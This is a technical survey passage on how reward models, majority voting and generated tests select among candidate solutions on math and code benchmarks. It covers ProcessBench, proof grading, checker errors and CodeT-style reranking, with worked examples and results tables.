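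In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, a paper from Alibaba's Qwen team, the small mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct wrote 64 solutions to each of the 30 problems of AIME 2024. At least one solution was correct for 15 problems, but a vote among the solutions selected the correct answer for only 5. An outcome reward model selected it for 11, and the process reward models for between 3 and 7. On 40 easier problems from the 2023 AMC contests, at least one solution was correct for 38. The vote selected the correct answer for 31 of the 40, and no reward model did so for more than 30.

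### How reward models compare with the vote

The Qwen team's best-of-8 comparison covers more problems. The team used a much larger generator, Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, and tested 11 process reward models and one outcome reward model. The previous section gave averages over seven benchmarks, and the individual results for MATH and OlympiadBench show the effect of difficulty.

| Selection from eight solutions | MATH | OlympiadBench |
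|---|---|---|
| Pass@8 | 93.2% | 62.4% |
| Outcome reward model | 89.8% | 54.5% |
| Best process reward model | 89.9% | 52.9% |
| Majority vote | 88.6% | 50.1% |
| Worst process reward model | 85.1% | 46.5% |
| Process reward models below the vote | 7 of 11 | 8 of 11 |

On MATH, perfect selection would beat the vote by only 4.6 points, and the best reward model beat it by 1.3. On OlympiadBench, perfect selection would beat the vote by 12.3 points, and the best reward model beat it by 4.4. The harder set separates reward models from the vote more clearly. The outcome reward model also did better on OlympiadBench than any process reward model, the reverse of the 2023 ranking. These models differ in size and training data, so the reversal shows only that step labels don't guarantee better selection, not that outcome labels are better.

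A trained reward model can lose to a simple majority vote partly because the vote uses information that most reward models never receive. A model that scores solutions one at a time cannot account for the fact that six of the other seven candidates reached the same answer by different routes. Process reward models may also mark down a right answer because of a flaw in the reasoning, which lowers their scores when the benchmark checks only the answer.

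The results also depend on the generator's size. The Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter process reward model beat the vote on all seven benchmarks when the solutions came from a generator of the same size. With the 72-billion-parameter generator, it averaged 69.9 per cent, just below the vote's 70.2. The team took this as a sign that a small reward model has trouble judging a much larger generator's work.

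The paper also reports results, including pass@1, for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose generator. These results are enough to calculate the share of headroom that a 72-billion-parameter outcome reward model closes on three of the problem sets.

| Problem set | Pass@1 | Majority vote | Outcome reward model | Pass@8 | Headroom closed by vote | Headroom closed by reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
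| GSM8K | 91.2% | 93.7% | 95.4% | 96.9% | 44% | 74% |
| MATH | 74.0% | 80.3% | 84.2% | 89.6% | 40% | 65% |
| OlympiadBench | 36.9% | 45.8% | 48.6% | 58.4% | 41% | 54% |

The vote gained about two fifths of the headroom on every set, while the reward model's share fell as the problems got harder. The reward model still added the most points on OlympiadBench, which had the most headroom. These results cover only one generator and one reward model, but the pattern is what one would expect if harder problems make solutions harder to judge as well as to write.

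### Contest scores in late 2026

All of these generators are weak by current standards. According to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*, OpenAI's 2021 system scored 55 per cent on a test of grade-school problems on which children aged nine to 12 scored 60, and by 2023 the company's best model could solve such problems easily. The AIME stayed difficult only a little longer. In 2025, Balunovic and colleagues measured 95.0 per cent for GPT-5 on that year's problems, compared with 84.4 for the top 1 per cent of human contestants. In April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led Vals AI's public leaderboard, *AIME* (2026), with 98.13 per cent. Vals AI has since stopped running the test on new models because scores have saturated.

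AI systems have since done well on harder mathematics too. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) reports that systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu earned full marks at the IMO in July 2026 under official grading. Only seven of the 666 human contestants did so. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level problems.

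A generator with a pass@1 of 98 per cent has a headroom of at most 2 points, which is less than one problem on a 30-problem AIME, so the AIME could not distinguish even a perfect reward model from random choice. There are contest problems that the best models failed, such as the 12 from 2025 that *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) uses, but each problem in a set that small is worth about 8 points.

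The AIMO prize, a series of contests for AI systems on olympiad-style problems, shows the same change. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) compares its three rounds. The 2024 winner solved 29 of 50 problems by voting over 48 samples, and the 2025 winner solved 34 with 64 samples and a trained selector. In 2026 the paper's own entry solved 42 by voting over 8 samples from an off-the-shelf model, and the top entry solved 46. The problems changed each round, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but better generators seem to have contributed far more than better selection.

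### Why papers still rerank MATH-500

MATH-500 is also too easy for the strongest models. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) finds that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 no longer report a score on it. But Gan, Zhou and colleagues use MATH-500 for all their best-of-n tests in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026).

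They can do so because their generators are older or smaller. The six open models have between 1.7 and 70 billion parameters, and their pass@1 ranges from 43.6 to 79.2 per cent, which leaves plenty of room for selection to improve accuracy. Small models also make large pools practical. The pools hold up to 128 candidates per problem, which requires 384,000 solutions from the six generators. MATH-500 is also convenient because its answers are easy to check, older results are available for comparison, and the human step labels in PRM800K are for problems of the same kind.

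The paper's method, reasoning state propagation, addresses a weakness of the 2023 approach. When the score is a product of step probabilities, one bad step lowers it for good, even if the solution later corrects the mistake. Gan and colleagues instead estimate two probabilities at each step t: the chance α_t that the step breaks a sound argument, and the chance β_t that it repairs a broken one. The probability p_t that the argument is sound after the step is then:

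$$p_t = p_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-p_{t-1})\,\beta_t$$

Suppose an error has reduced this probability to 0.2, and the next step fixes the error, with α = 0.05 and β = 0.9. The probability rises to 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.91. The probability after the last step is the score of the whole solution.

The method raised accuracy from 64.4 per cent for a single sample to 74.4 per cent, averaged over the six generators and pools of 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 candidates. The Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter process reward model reached 74.1 per cent on the same test. The difference of 0.3 points is one or two problems in 500, too small to show which is better. The comparison also omits majority voting, so it does not show whether either model beats simply choosing the most common answer.

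Larger differences on the same pools are still informative. One of the generators, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, is a reasoning model, a type that often corrects its own work. On its solutions, a process reward model trained only on step labels scored 46.0 per cent, worse than the 51.6 per cent of a single random sample, while the new method scored 63.3. This fits the idea that labels which stop at the first error prepare a reward model badly for solutions that recover from errors. However, a model trained only on final answers, which does not model repairs, scored 62.4, so most of the improvement may come from outcome labels rather than from modelling repairs.

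In a further experiment, the researchers trained their model without any step labels. Its best-of-n accuracy on MATH-500 fell by just 0.2 points, from 74.4 to 74.2, but its score on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution, fell from 65.8 to 56.2. Reranking MATH-500 therefore barely reflected the model's weaker ability to find errors. Researchers can still use it to compare training methods with little compute and to identify reward models that do worse than chance, at least for generators of this strength. A separate test on harder problems is needed to show whether the same reward model would help a stronger generator, since the Qwen team's small reward model lost its advantage over the vote when only the generator changed.

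## Does a correct final answer mean a correct solution?

A solution can reach the right final answer through errors that cancel or through a lucky guess, and a checker that compares only final answers accepts it either way. The marble problem from the previous section shows how errors can cancel. It asks for the number of different groups of two among six marbles, three of them yellow and identical, and the answer is 7. An invented solution might read:

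1. Six marbles form 6 × 5 / 2 = 14 pairs.
2. Some marbles are identical, so this total counts every group twice.
3. There are 14 / 2 = 7 groups.

The first step should give 15, and the second is false, because the total counts the pair of red and green only once. The checker still marks the solution as correct, although the method would usually fail with a different set of marbles.

An incomplete argument can pass too. In the AIME problem about number bases, a solver could try every base from 10 to 50, find that 21 and 49 work, and answer 70 without showing that no larger base works. That solution would get the same mark as a full proof.

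### How often right answers come with faulty steps

In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how common such solutions are. They had 12 open models write solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, another set of olympiad-level problems, then chose equal numbers with right and wrong final answers. Annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics looked for the first wrong step in each solution. Three annotators checked each one, and up to two more joined if they disagreed. The researchers dropped the solution if no three annotators agreed. They discarded about 30 per cent of the solutions during annotation and kept 3,400.

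| Problem set | Solutions with a right answer | Of these, with a faulty step | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| MATH | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

The share rose with difficulty for every generator. Not all of these solutions reached the correct answer by luck, because the annotators also counted a missing justification as an error, which would include the incomplete search for bases. The generators were much weaker than today's.

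Stronger models still give correct answers without valid solutions, though how often varies widely. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) asked former olympiad contestants to judge the full reasoning behind correct answers to recent contest problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 had similar final-answer accuracy, but once answers also needed a valid proof, Gemini lost only 8 per cent of that accuracy and o3 lost almost 30 per cent. On the research-level problems of *IMProofBench* (2025), the newer GPT-5.4 scored 75 per cent on final answers and gave complete solutions in 49 per cent of cases, though only 45 of the questions allow both kinds of grading.

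### Asking for the first wrong step

ProcessBench also tests models by giving them a problem and a solution divided into steps, and asking them to name the first wrong step or report that there is none. One problem asks for the integer n from 0 to 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, but its third step uses the false rule cos θ = cos(180° − θ) and gets 28° instead of 152°, so the model should name the third step. The benchmark ignores later steps because it is often unclear whether valid algebra on a wrong value should count as correct.

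The score combines two accuracies. One is the share of faulty solutions in which the model names exactly the right step (a_err), and the other is the share of sound solutions that it accepts (a_ok). The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,a_{\text{err}}\,a_{\text{ok}}}{a_{\text{err}} + a_{\text{ok}}}$$

A model that accepts every solution gets an F1 of 0, because it finds none of the errors (a_err is 0). On Omni-MATH, a process reward model trained on PRM800K's human step labels found 29.8 per cent of the errors and accepted 86.1 per cent of the sound solutions, for an F1 of 44.3.

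In December 2024 that model had the highest average score, 56.5, of the process reward models tested. Others did well only on easy problems. Skywork-PRM-7B, for example, scored 70.8 on GSM8K but 21.0 on Omni-MATH. General language models prompted to review the steps often did better. GPT-4o scored 61.9, and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, scored 87.9. Zheng and colleagues suggest that such models benefit from reasoning about a step before judging it, whereas a process reward model has to output a score directly.

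### Why best-of-n can mislead about process reward models

The same Alibaba team, Qwen, argued in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that best-of-n accuracy is a poor measure of whether a process reward model can check steps. Suppose that only one of eight solutions, the faulty marble solution above, reaches the right answer, 7. A perfect judge of steps would give all eight a low score and might well choose one with a wrong answer. A model that missed the errors but recognised 7 as a likely answer would choose correctly. Best-of-8 accuracy would favour the second model, although it is worse at checking steps.

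Many process reward models overlook such errors. The team tested them on the ProcessBench solutions that have a right answer but a faulty step. On the 259 such solutions from Omni-MATH, a model trained on the public Math-Shepherd dataset found the faulty step in 1.2 per cent, and one trained on human labels found it in 28.2 per cent. The team's own models, with 7 and 72 billion parameters, found it in 56.0 and 64.5 per cent.

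Part of the explanation is how developers label the training data. Human step labels are expensive, so a common method, Monte Carlo estimation, has a generator continue the solution several times from each step. The Qwen team's version uses eight continuations and counts a step as correct if any of them reaches the right answer. The label therefore records whether the generator can still reach the right answer, not whether the step is true. In the marble example, one continuation might recount the groups after "14 pairs" and arrive at 7, which would give the false step a positive label.

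To compare three sources of labels, the team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each. The table shows the results for these models and three finished models on solutions written by a small generator, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct.

| Selector | Best-of-8 accuracy, average of seven sets | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Monte Carlo labels (860,000 solutions) | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Trained on an LLM judge's labels (860,000) | 65.3% | 46.5 |
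| Trained on human labels (264,000) | 64.9% | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 67.6% | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B (outcome reward model) | 68.9% | 38.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 69.3% | 78.3 |
| Majority vote | 66.2% | n/a |

The first three models rank in opposite orders on the two tests. Their best-of-8 results differ by only one point, which is too little to show that human labels make selection worse. Best-of-8 accuracy therefore barely reflected a 16-point difference in the ability to find errors. The results differ most clearly for the outcome reward model, which was the second-best selector but had the lowest ProcessBench score in the table. That isn't surprising, since its developers trained it on complete solutions and ProcessBench required it to score unfinished ones.

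The two abilities do not always conflict. The team trained its own process reward models only on solutions where the Monte Carlo labels and an LLM judge agreed on where the error was, and these models did well on both tests. In an earlier experiment, this filter kept about 40 per cent of the data. The same team built the benchmark, made the argument and trained the winning models, so the comparison isn't independent. But in September 2026 Gan and colleagues, who work with models of similar size, found a Qwen2.5-Math-PRM strongest overall on ProcessBench, although their own method beat it on the MATH part.

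The Qwen team also claims that optimising process reward models for best-of-n pushes them towards judging outcomes. If a solution's score is the product or the minimum of its step scores, the lowest step score largely determines it. Four of the models examined gave their lowest score to the final step, which usually states the answer, in more than 40 per cent of solutions. The team's own models did this much less often. The pattern fits the claim but doesn't establish the cause, because labels based on reaching the right answer could produce it without any tuning for best-of-n.

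### When only the answer matters

Best-of-n accuracy is arguably the right test for someone who wants only the answer. A person who needs to know how many groups of marbles there are still gets the right number, 7, if the system picks a faulty solution that ends in 7. For that purpose, a reward model should estimate how likely the final answer is to be right, and should not reject a right answer because of a flawed step.

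Some selection methods are designed on this basis. *Fixing the Broken Compass* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compares methods by final answer alone. Its own method, CRISP, pools the scores of solutions with the same answer, a form of the weighted voting described earlier. On MATH-500 problems, with solutions generated by Llama3.1-8B and scored by a process reward model, CRISP was right 67 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for choosing the solution with the highest score. CRISP also uses good partial solutions to guide further sampling, so pooling may not account for the whole gain.

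The reply is sound within its limits, but best-of-n accuracy still can't be used as evidence that a model checks reasoning. Checking the reasoning matters when a student will learn from the solution, or when developers use step scores to train a generator, which could then learn to repeat faulty steps. It matters most for proofs, because the answer consists of the reasoning.

### Harder tests of step checking

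The errors in ProcessBench come from 2024 models. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used stronger generators and harder problems. The researchers collected 80 problems from ten olympiad-level competitions, all from 2024 or later, and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write step-by-step solutions. They kept 200 solutions, and specialists spent over 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps in them. The specialists judged later steps more strictly than the ProcessBench annotators did, marking any step derived from an earlier mistake as wrong. More than three quarters of the samples were open-ended, so a model usually couldn't pass by recognising a known answer.

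Finding the first wrong step uses the same F1 score as before, which allows a comparison between the two benchmarks.

| Model | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 61.2 | 16.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 58.0 | 2.5 |

GPT-5 scored highest on Hard2Verify, with 69.7, followed by the open-weight model gpt-oss-120B with 60.6. The weaker models failed mainly because they accepted nearly every step. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general claim but proved it for only one input, and the verifier, Seed-OSS-36B, accepted the step.

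Raising gpt-oss-120B from low to high reasoning effort increased its F1 for judging individual steps from 61.5 to 74.6. But for the smaller gpt-oss-20B, taking a majority vote over up to 16 quick judgements gave almost no improvement, probably because the quick judgements all miss the same subtle errors, which voting cannot correct.

Pandit and colleagues also had the three generators check their own solutions. On most problems, each judged a larger share of steps accurately than it had written correctly, which the researchers interpreted as a sign that checking is easier than solving. However, this is a low bar, because a model could match its share of correct steps by calling every step correct. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) also gives reason for caution, since GPT-5.5 made relatively few reasoning errors in its own proofs but overlooked many in other proofs.

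Newer models find more of the errors in at least some proofs. In *FaithSieve* (2026), GPT-5.4 located the first error, or correctly reported that there was none, in 72.3 per cent of olympiad-style proofs. It correctly judged whether the proof was valid in 88.3 per cent. A system that added formal checks of individual steps raised these figures to 81.4 and 93.7 per cent. GPT-4o, a much older model, wrote the proofs, so the errors were probably easier to find than those in Hard2Verify.

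### Grading and reranking proofs

Many olympiad problems ask for a proof and have no short answer to compare. Computers can check proofs in formal languages such as Lean, but a human or a language model must grade contest proofs written in ordinary prose. A model can also be much better at finding answers than at writing proofs. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 scored 65.6 per cent on olympiad problems with short answers but earned only 20.0 per cent of the available marks on the advanced set of proof problems.

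Three studies compare model graders with human experts. Dekoninck and colleagues had 13 judges mark 5,062 proofs by language models as right or wrong. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, had experts grade 435 proofs from 0 to 7, the scale used at olympiads. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, inserted subtle errors into correct proofs for the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. This produced 48 flawed versions, each designed to lose a certain number of points.

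| Study | Measure of agreement | Between experts | Best model with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dekoninck and colleagues | Same verdict, right or wrong | 90.4% | 89.3% (GPT-5) |
| Ma and colleagues | Grades within one point | 87.5% | 76.5% with a marking scheme and reference solution, 49.5% with neither (o3) |
| Ospanov and colleagues | Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.76 | Below 0.70 with both, at most 0.53 with neither |

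Quadratic weighted kappa is 1 when the grades are identical and 0 when agreement is no better than chance. It weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap of four points counts 16 times as much as a gap of one.

Model graders look almost as good as human graders in the first study, but not in the other two. One reason is that the tasks differ. When Dekoninck and colleagues gave GPT-5 a reference solution, its accuracy barely changed, from 89.3 to 89.0 per cent. In the study by Ma and colleagues, o3's average error fell from 1.68 points to 0.96 when it had both the marking scheme and the reference solution, and the marking scheme alone accounted for most of the improvement. Some of the difficulty therefore seems to be knowing how many points to deduct for a gap, which a right-or-wrong verdict doesn't require. The flaws in the third study's proofs were also deliberate and subtle,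 and with only 48 proofs its estimates are rough.

High agreement can also be misleading. Only 36 per cent of the test proofs in the first study were correct, so a grader that rejected every proof would have scored 64 per cent, more than GPT-4.1's 61.4 per cent. Three of the four models tested on their own proofs graded them less accurately than other models' proofs. This is a problem for systems that use the same model to generate and select solutions.

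Selection can still improve proofs considerably. Dekoninck and colleagues had o4-mini write eight proofs per problem and then choose among them. Human judges accepted 26 per cent of its proofs without selection and about 36 per cent when o4-mini graded each proof separately and kept the best. The judges accepted up to 47 per cent when o4-mini compared proofs in pairs. Separate grading stopped helping after about five candidates, while comparing pairs kept helping beyond that.

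Ma and colleagues reranked 16 proofs per problem with their grader, ProofGrader. The chosen proofs averaged 4.14 points out of 7, compared with 2.48 for those chosen by a simple right-or-wrong grader and 4.62 for those chosen by human experts. ProofGrader closed 78 per cent of the gap between the right-or-wrong grader and the experts. This percentage is measured from another grader's result, whereas the share of headroom defined earlier is measured from a random choice. ProofGrader had a reference solution and a marking scheme, which a reward model would not have for new problems. Their absence may harm reranking less than the errors in absolute grades suggest, since without them the rank correlation between o3's grades and the experts' fell only from 0.50 to 0.44.

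According to *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), the best cheap open-weight judges match frontier models at deciding whether a proof is right or wrong, at 1 to 10 per cent of the cost. Requiring several judges to agree that a proof is right lets through fewer wrong proofs than a majority vote, but it also rejects more right ones.

### When the checker is wrong

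Even when only the answer matters, the checker can misjudge it. A program that looks for a boxed answer finds nothing if the solution ends with "the sum is therefore 70". It may also fail to recognise an equivalent form. Luong and colleagues give the example of "all real numbers except −4", which is correct when the reference answer is (−∞, −4) ∪ (−4, ∞). Both cases are false fails, in which the checker rejects a correct solution.

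To avoid such errors, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro extract each final answer and compare its meaning with the reference. They tested this checker against human grades on 800 solutions. It rejected 8 of the 525 right ones (1.5 per cent) and accepted 1 of the 275 wrong ones (0.4 per cent).

Error rates this low hardly affect a comparison between two rerankers in the middle of the scale. A reranker with a true accuracy of 60 per cent would score about 59.3 per cent with this checker. The errors matter more near the top, because a selector that was always right would score only 98.5 per cent, and the best generators already exceed 98 per cent on the AIME without selection.

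Rare false passes can also inflate pass@n. Suppose that all 64 candidates for a problem are wrong and the checker accepts each with a probability of 1 in 275. If these errors were independent, it would accept at least one candidate about 21 per cent of the time, and pass@64 would count the problem as solved. This would increase the apparent headroom, and every reward model would seem to close less of it. A single observed error gives only a rough estimate of the rate, which could plausibly be between 0.01 and 2 per cent. Errors on the same problem also tend to repeat, which would reduce the inflation.

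A model-based checker interprets language, which introduces a different source of error. If a solution gives two answers, or presents a wrong answer as equivalent to the right one, the checker has to determine which one is its final answer, and persuasive wording could lead to a wrong verdict. Passing the checker only the extracted answer reduces this risk, but extracting the answer still requires interpretation.

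Reference answers can be wrong too. A reward model then gets no credit for picking a correct solution and is credited for picking one that repeats the reference's mistake. The annotation of ProcessBench hints at how often this happens. In under 1 per cent of cases, the annotators found no error in a solution whose answer disagreed with the reference. Zheng and colleagues discarded these solutions, most of which came from the two olympiad-level sets. Some may contain errors that the annotators missed, and others may be correct solutions marked wrong because of a mistake in the reference answer or in the comparison with it.

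A wrong label does more damage in a comparison test than in a large pool, because it can reverse how an item is scored. Malik and colleagues built the mathematics part of RewardBench 2 from questions people had asked chatbots, and took the most common answer among model responses as provisionally correct. If the program misreads an answer, or if the most common answer is wrong, the item can list a right solution among its wrong ones. A reward model that prefers that solution then loses a point. The set has only 183 items, so the researchers could check every one by hand.

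## What do code benchmarks measure when programs are reranked?

A typical hidden test in a code benchmark runs the candidate program on an input and compares its output with the expected one. The program has to pass every test, so a reranking score measures how often the selector picks a program that is correct on the inputs the benchmark's makers chose.

A program can pass on those inputs and still be wrong. One problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, is to check whether every element of a second list is smaller than the element in the same position of the first. One of its tests expects False for (1, 2, 3) and (2, 3, 4). A function that compares only the first element of each list passes this test but wrongly returns True for (3, 1) and (2, 5).

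### The main kinds of programming task

| Benchmarks | Candidate | What the hidden tests check | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, MBPP | One short Python function | Return values on a few inputs | Many unusual inputs, and how clear or efficient the code is |
| CodeContests, LiveCodeBench | A complete program that reads input and prints output | Output on many inputs, within limits on time and memory | Readability, security and ease of later changes |
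| BigCodeBench | A function that calls software libraries | Results in set scenarios | Other uses of the same libraries, and code quality |
| SWE-bench | A patch, meaning a set of edits to an existing project | Whether the reported fault is gone and old features still work | Features without tests, and whether the edit suits the project's design |

HumanEval has about eight tests per problem, and its enlarged version, HumanEval+, has hundreds. MBPP has about three, and its enlarged version, MBPP+, has about a hundred. CodeContests, which draws on the competition site Codeforces, has about 200. LiveCodeBench also uses contest problems and records when each one appeared, which helps researchers avoid problems that a model saw in training.

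BigCodeBench has longer instructions than HumanEval+ and MBPP+, and its problems require a wider range of function calls. In *Pragmatic Reasoning Improves LLM Code Generation*, Cao, Apel and colleagues (2025) found that every reranker they tried solved fewer problems on BigCodeBench than on either of the other two benchmarks.

SWE-bench is the closest to everyday software work. Its problems are real bug reports and feature requests from public projects, and an agent (a language model that can open files and run commands) explores the project before it writes a patch. Many studies use SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that people have validated. According to *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026), the checker restores the project to its state before the real fix, applies the agent's patch and runs the project's tests. The problem counts as resolved only if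 the tests that failed before the fix now pass and those that passed before still pass.

No test suite covers everything a user wants. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) says that unit tests, which check small pieces of a program, need few resources to run at scale and are fairly robust, but cover only a small part of what the user intends. A reward model that prefers a clean, well-designed patch to an ugly one scores no higher on SWE-bench if both patches pass the tests.

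### Choosing among programs that have no short answer

Majority voting is much less useful on the text of programs than on mathematical answers, as an experiment in *Keep the Lineages Alive* (Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) shows. The experiment used LLaDA-1.5, a small language model, to generate 16 candidates per problem, and counted two programs as the same answer only if their code was identical apart from layout. On HumanEval, majority voting solved 41.5 per cent of the problems, the same as choosing the program in which the generator was most confident. Choosing among the same programs with a code reward model, AceCodeRM-7B, solved 56.1 per cent. On GSM8K's word problems, where votes were counted on numerical answers, majority voting beat choosing by the generator's confidence by 3 points.

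A selector can instead pick from the largest group of programs that give the same outputs, or it can run generated tests. CodeT, a method from Microsoft that Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CODET*, introduced, combines the two ideas:

1. A language model writes many programs for the problem.
2. The same model writes many tests for it. The researchers first remove any example inputs and outputs from the problem statement, so that the model cannot copy them.
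3. A computer runs every program on every test.
4. Programs that pass exactly the same tests form a group.
5. Each group's score is the number of programs in it multiplied by the number of tests they pass. The method returns any program from the group with the highest score.

The paper's example is a function f that returns the square of a number. The programs and tests below are invented to fit its pattern. The last two tests are wrong because the model that wrote them doubled the input instead of squaring it.

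| Test | `n * n` | `n ** 2` | `n * 2` |
|---|---|---|---|
| f(3) = 9 | pass | pass | fail |
| f(0) = 0 | pass | pass | pass |
| f(2) = 4 | pass | pass | pass |
| f(3) = 6 | fail | fail | pass |
| f(1) = 2 | fail | fail | pass |

The doubling program passes four tests and the two squaring programs pass three, so choosing the program that passes the most tests would give the wrong answer. CodeT scores the squaring programs 2 × 3 = 6 and the doubling program 1 × 4 = 4, so it correctly selects a squaring program.

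CodeT relies on wrong programs rarely agreeing by chance. If the generator had written two doubling programs, their group would have scored 2 × 4 = 8 and won. A shared misunderstanding can therefore make CodeT choose a wrong program, just as a common wrong answer can win a majority vote.

The paper's results for its strongest generator, OpenAI's code-davinci-002, also let readers calculate how much of the headroom reranking closed. APPS contains problems from coding websites at three levels of difficulty.

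| Benchmark | Candidates (n) | Pass@1 | CodeT | Pass@n | Headroom closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 100 | 47.0% | 65.8% | 92.1% | 42% |
| MBPP | 100 | 58.1% | 67.7% | 84.5% | 36% |
| APPS, introductory | 50 | 27.2% | 34.6% | 59.4% | 23% |
| APPS, interview | 50 | 5.1% | 8.1% | 23.0% | 17% |
| APPS, competition | 50 | 1.8% | 2.2% | 12.1% | 4% |
| CodeContests | 1,000 | 0.7% | 2.1% | 13.9% | 11% |

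The pools differ in size, so the last column is only a rough comparison, but the method clearly works best on easy problems. On hard ones, correct programs are too rare to form large groups, and the model is probably worse at predicting the right outputs for its tests. The expected outputs do matter, since grouping programs by their outputs alone reached 55.1 per cent on HumanEval, about 11 points less than CodeT.

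Both methods have to run code, which can be unsafe, and many programs need files or services that a test machine lacks. Cao and colleagues compared four rerankers that score programs without running them. The simplest picks the program to which the generator assigns the highest probability given the instruction. Another also measures how well the instruction could be recovered from the program, and a third uses the number of words the candidates share.

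Their own method, CodeRSA, asks the model to describe what each candidate does, as if writing the instruction for it. It then compares the candidates in pairs. Let I₀ be the user's instruction, cᵢ and cⱼ two programs, Iᵢ and Iⱼ the descriptions written from them, and L(I, c) the log-probability of program c given instruction I. The first program wins the comparison if this margin is positive:

$$\Delta_{ij} = \big(L(I_0,c_i) - L(I_j,c_i)\big) - \big(L(I_0,c_j) - L(I_i,c_j)\big)$$

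Suppose the squaring program has a log-probability of −2 given "return the square" and −9 given "return twice the number". The doubling program has −5 given "return the square" and −8 given the description of the squaring program. The differences are 7 and 3, so the squaring program wins by 4. The final score combines a program's share of wins with its average log-probability over all the instructions. With ten candidates per problem, CodeRSA had the highest average accuracy in 10 of 12 combinations of generator and benchmark. None of the methods it was compared with ran any code, so the result doesn't show whether CodeRSA could compete with generated tests.

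### Keeping the benchmark's tests out of the selection

A reranker must not use the tests that decide its grade, because its best-of-n accuracy would then simply equal pass@n.

Researchers can break this rule by accident. Ahmadi and colleagues point out that MBPP's prompts show the same three tests that the benchmark uses for grading. HumanEval's prompts contain examples that reappear among the hidden tests. The team therefore chose not to select programs using the visible tests, although this would have taken less compute than running a reward model.

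Contest problems also come with public example tests, but private tests can determine the grade. In *MARTI-MARS²*, Wang and colleagues used the public tests to guide their search and the private tests only to report results. This separation is fair, but a system that runs the public tests has an advantage over a reward model that only reads the code, and anyone comparing the two should mention it.

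Recent benchmarks enforce the separation by design. In *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), a model evaluating a program can write and run its own tests in an isolated environment, but it has no access to the official tests or the reference solution. To report that the program gives wrong results, the model must submit code that generates an input on which the program should fail. The official judge can then check whether it does.

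*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) applies the same rule to SWE-bench Verified. An agent first writes eight patches per problem, and every selector chooses from these same patches. The hidden-test results are used only at the end, to grade the choices and calculate the ceiling.

### Reward models against generated tests

Ficek and colleagues at NVIDIA wanted candidate solutions of clearly different quality for *Scoring Verifiers*, which ordinary sampling does not reliably provide. They asked GPT-4o for both correct and "somewhat incorrect" solutions, and suggested mistakes such as ignoring the last element of a list or mishandling duplicates. When several programs passed the same share of the benchmark's tests, they kept the fastest.

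The researchers then picked up to five programs with evenly spread pass rates, always including the benchmark's reference solution. For example, if the available programs passed 100, 92, 77, 48, 30, 22 and 4 per cent of the tests, the evenly spaced targets would be 100, 76, 52, 28 and 4, and the closest programs would be those at 100, 77, 48, 30 and 4. They wrote 25 programs by hand where GPT-4o had not produced enough variety.

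| Ranking set | Source | Problems | Average tests per problem | Programs per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HE-R | HumanEval | 164 | 9.6 | 2 to 5 |
| HE-R+ | HumanEval+ | 164 | 764.1 | 5 |
| MBPP-R | MBPP | 974 | 3.0 | 2 to 5 |
| MBPP-R+ | MBPP+ | 378 | 108.5 | 5 |

The two sets with more tests are more useful because they can distinguish more levels of quality. With three tests, a program can only pass none, one, two or all of them.

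For the main comparison, each language model wrote ten tests per problem, and each reward model scored the programs directly. Random choice would put the best of five programs first 20 per cent of the time. If several programs tied for first place, the scorer received partial credit.

| Scorer | Method | Best program first, HE-R+ | Worst program last, HE-R+ | Best program first, MBPP-R+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
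| o3-mini | Generated tests | 88.2% | 84.0% | 79.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Generated tests | 83.8% | 81.4% | 77.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | Generated tests | 79.1% | 80.7% | 68.5% |
| AceCodeRM-32B | Reward model | 77.4% | 53.5% | 74.9% |
| Nemotron4-340B-Reward | Reward model | 76.2% | 59.2% | 75.1% |
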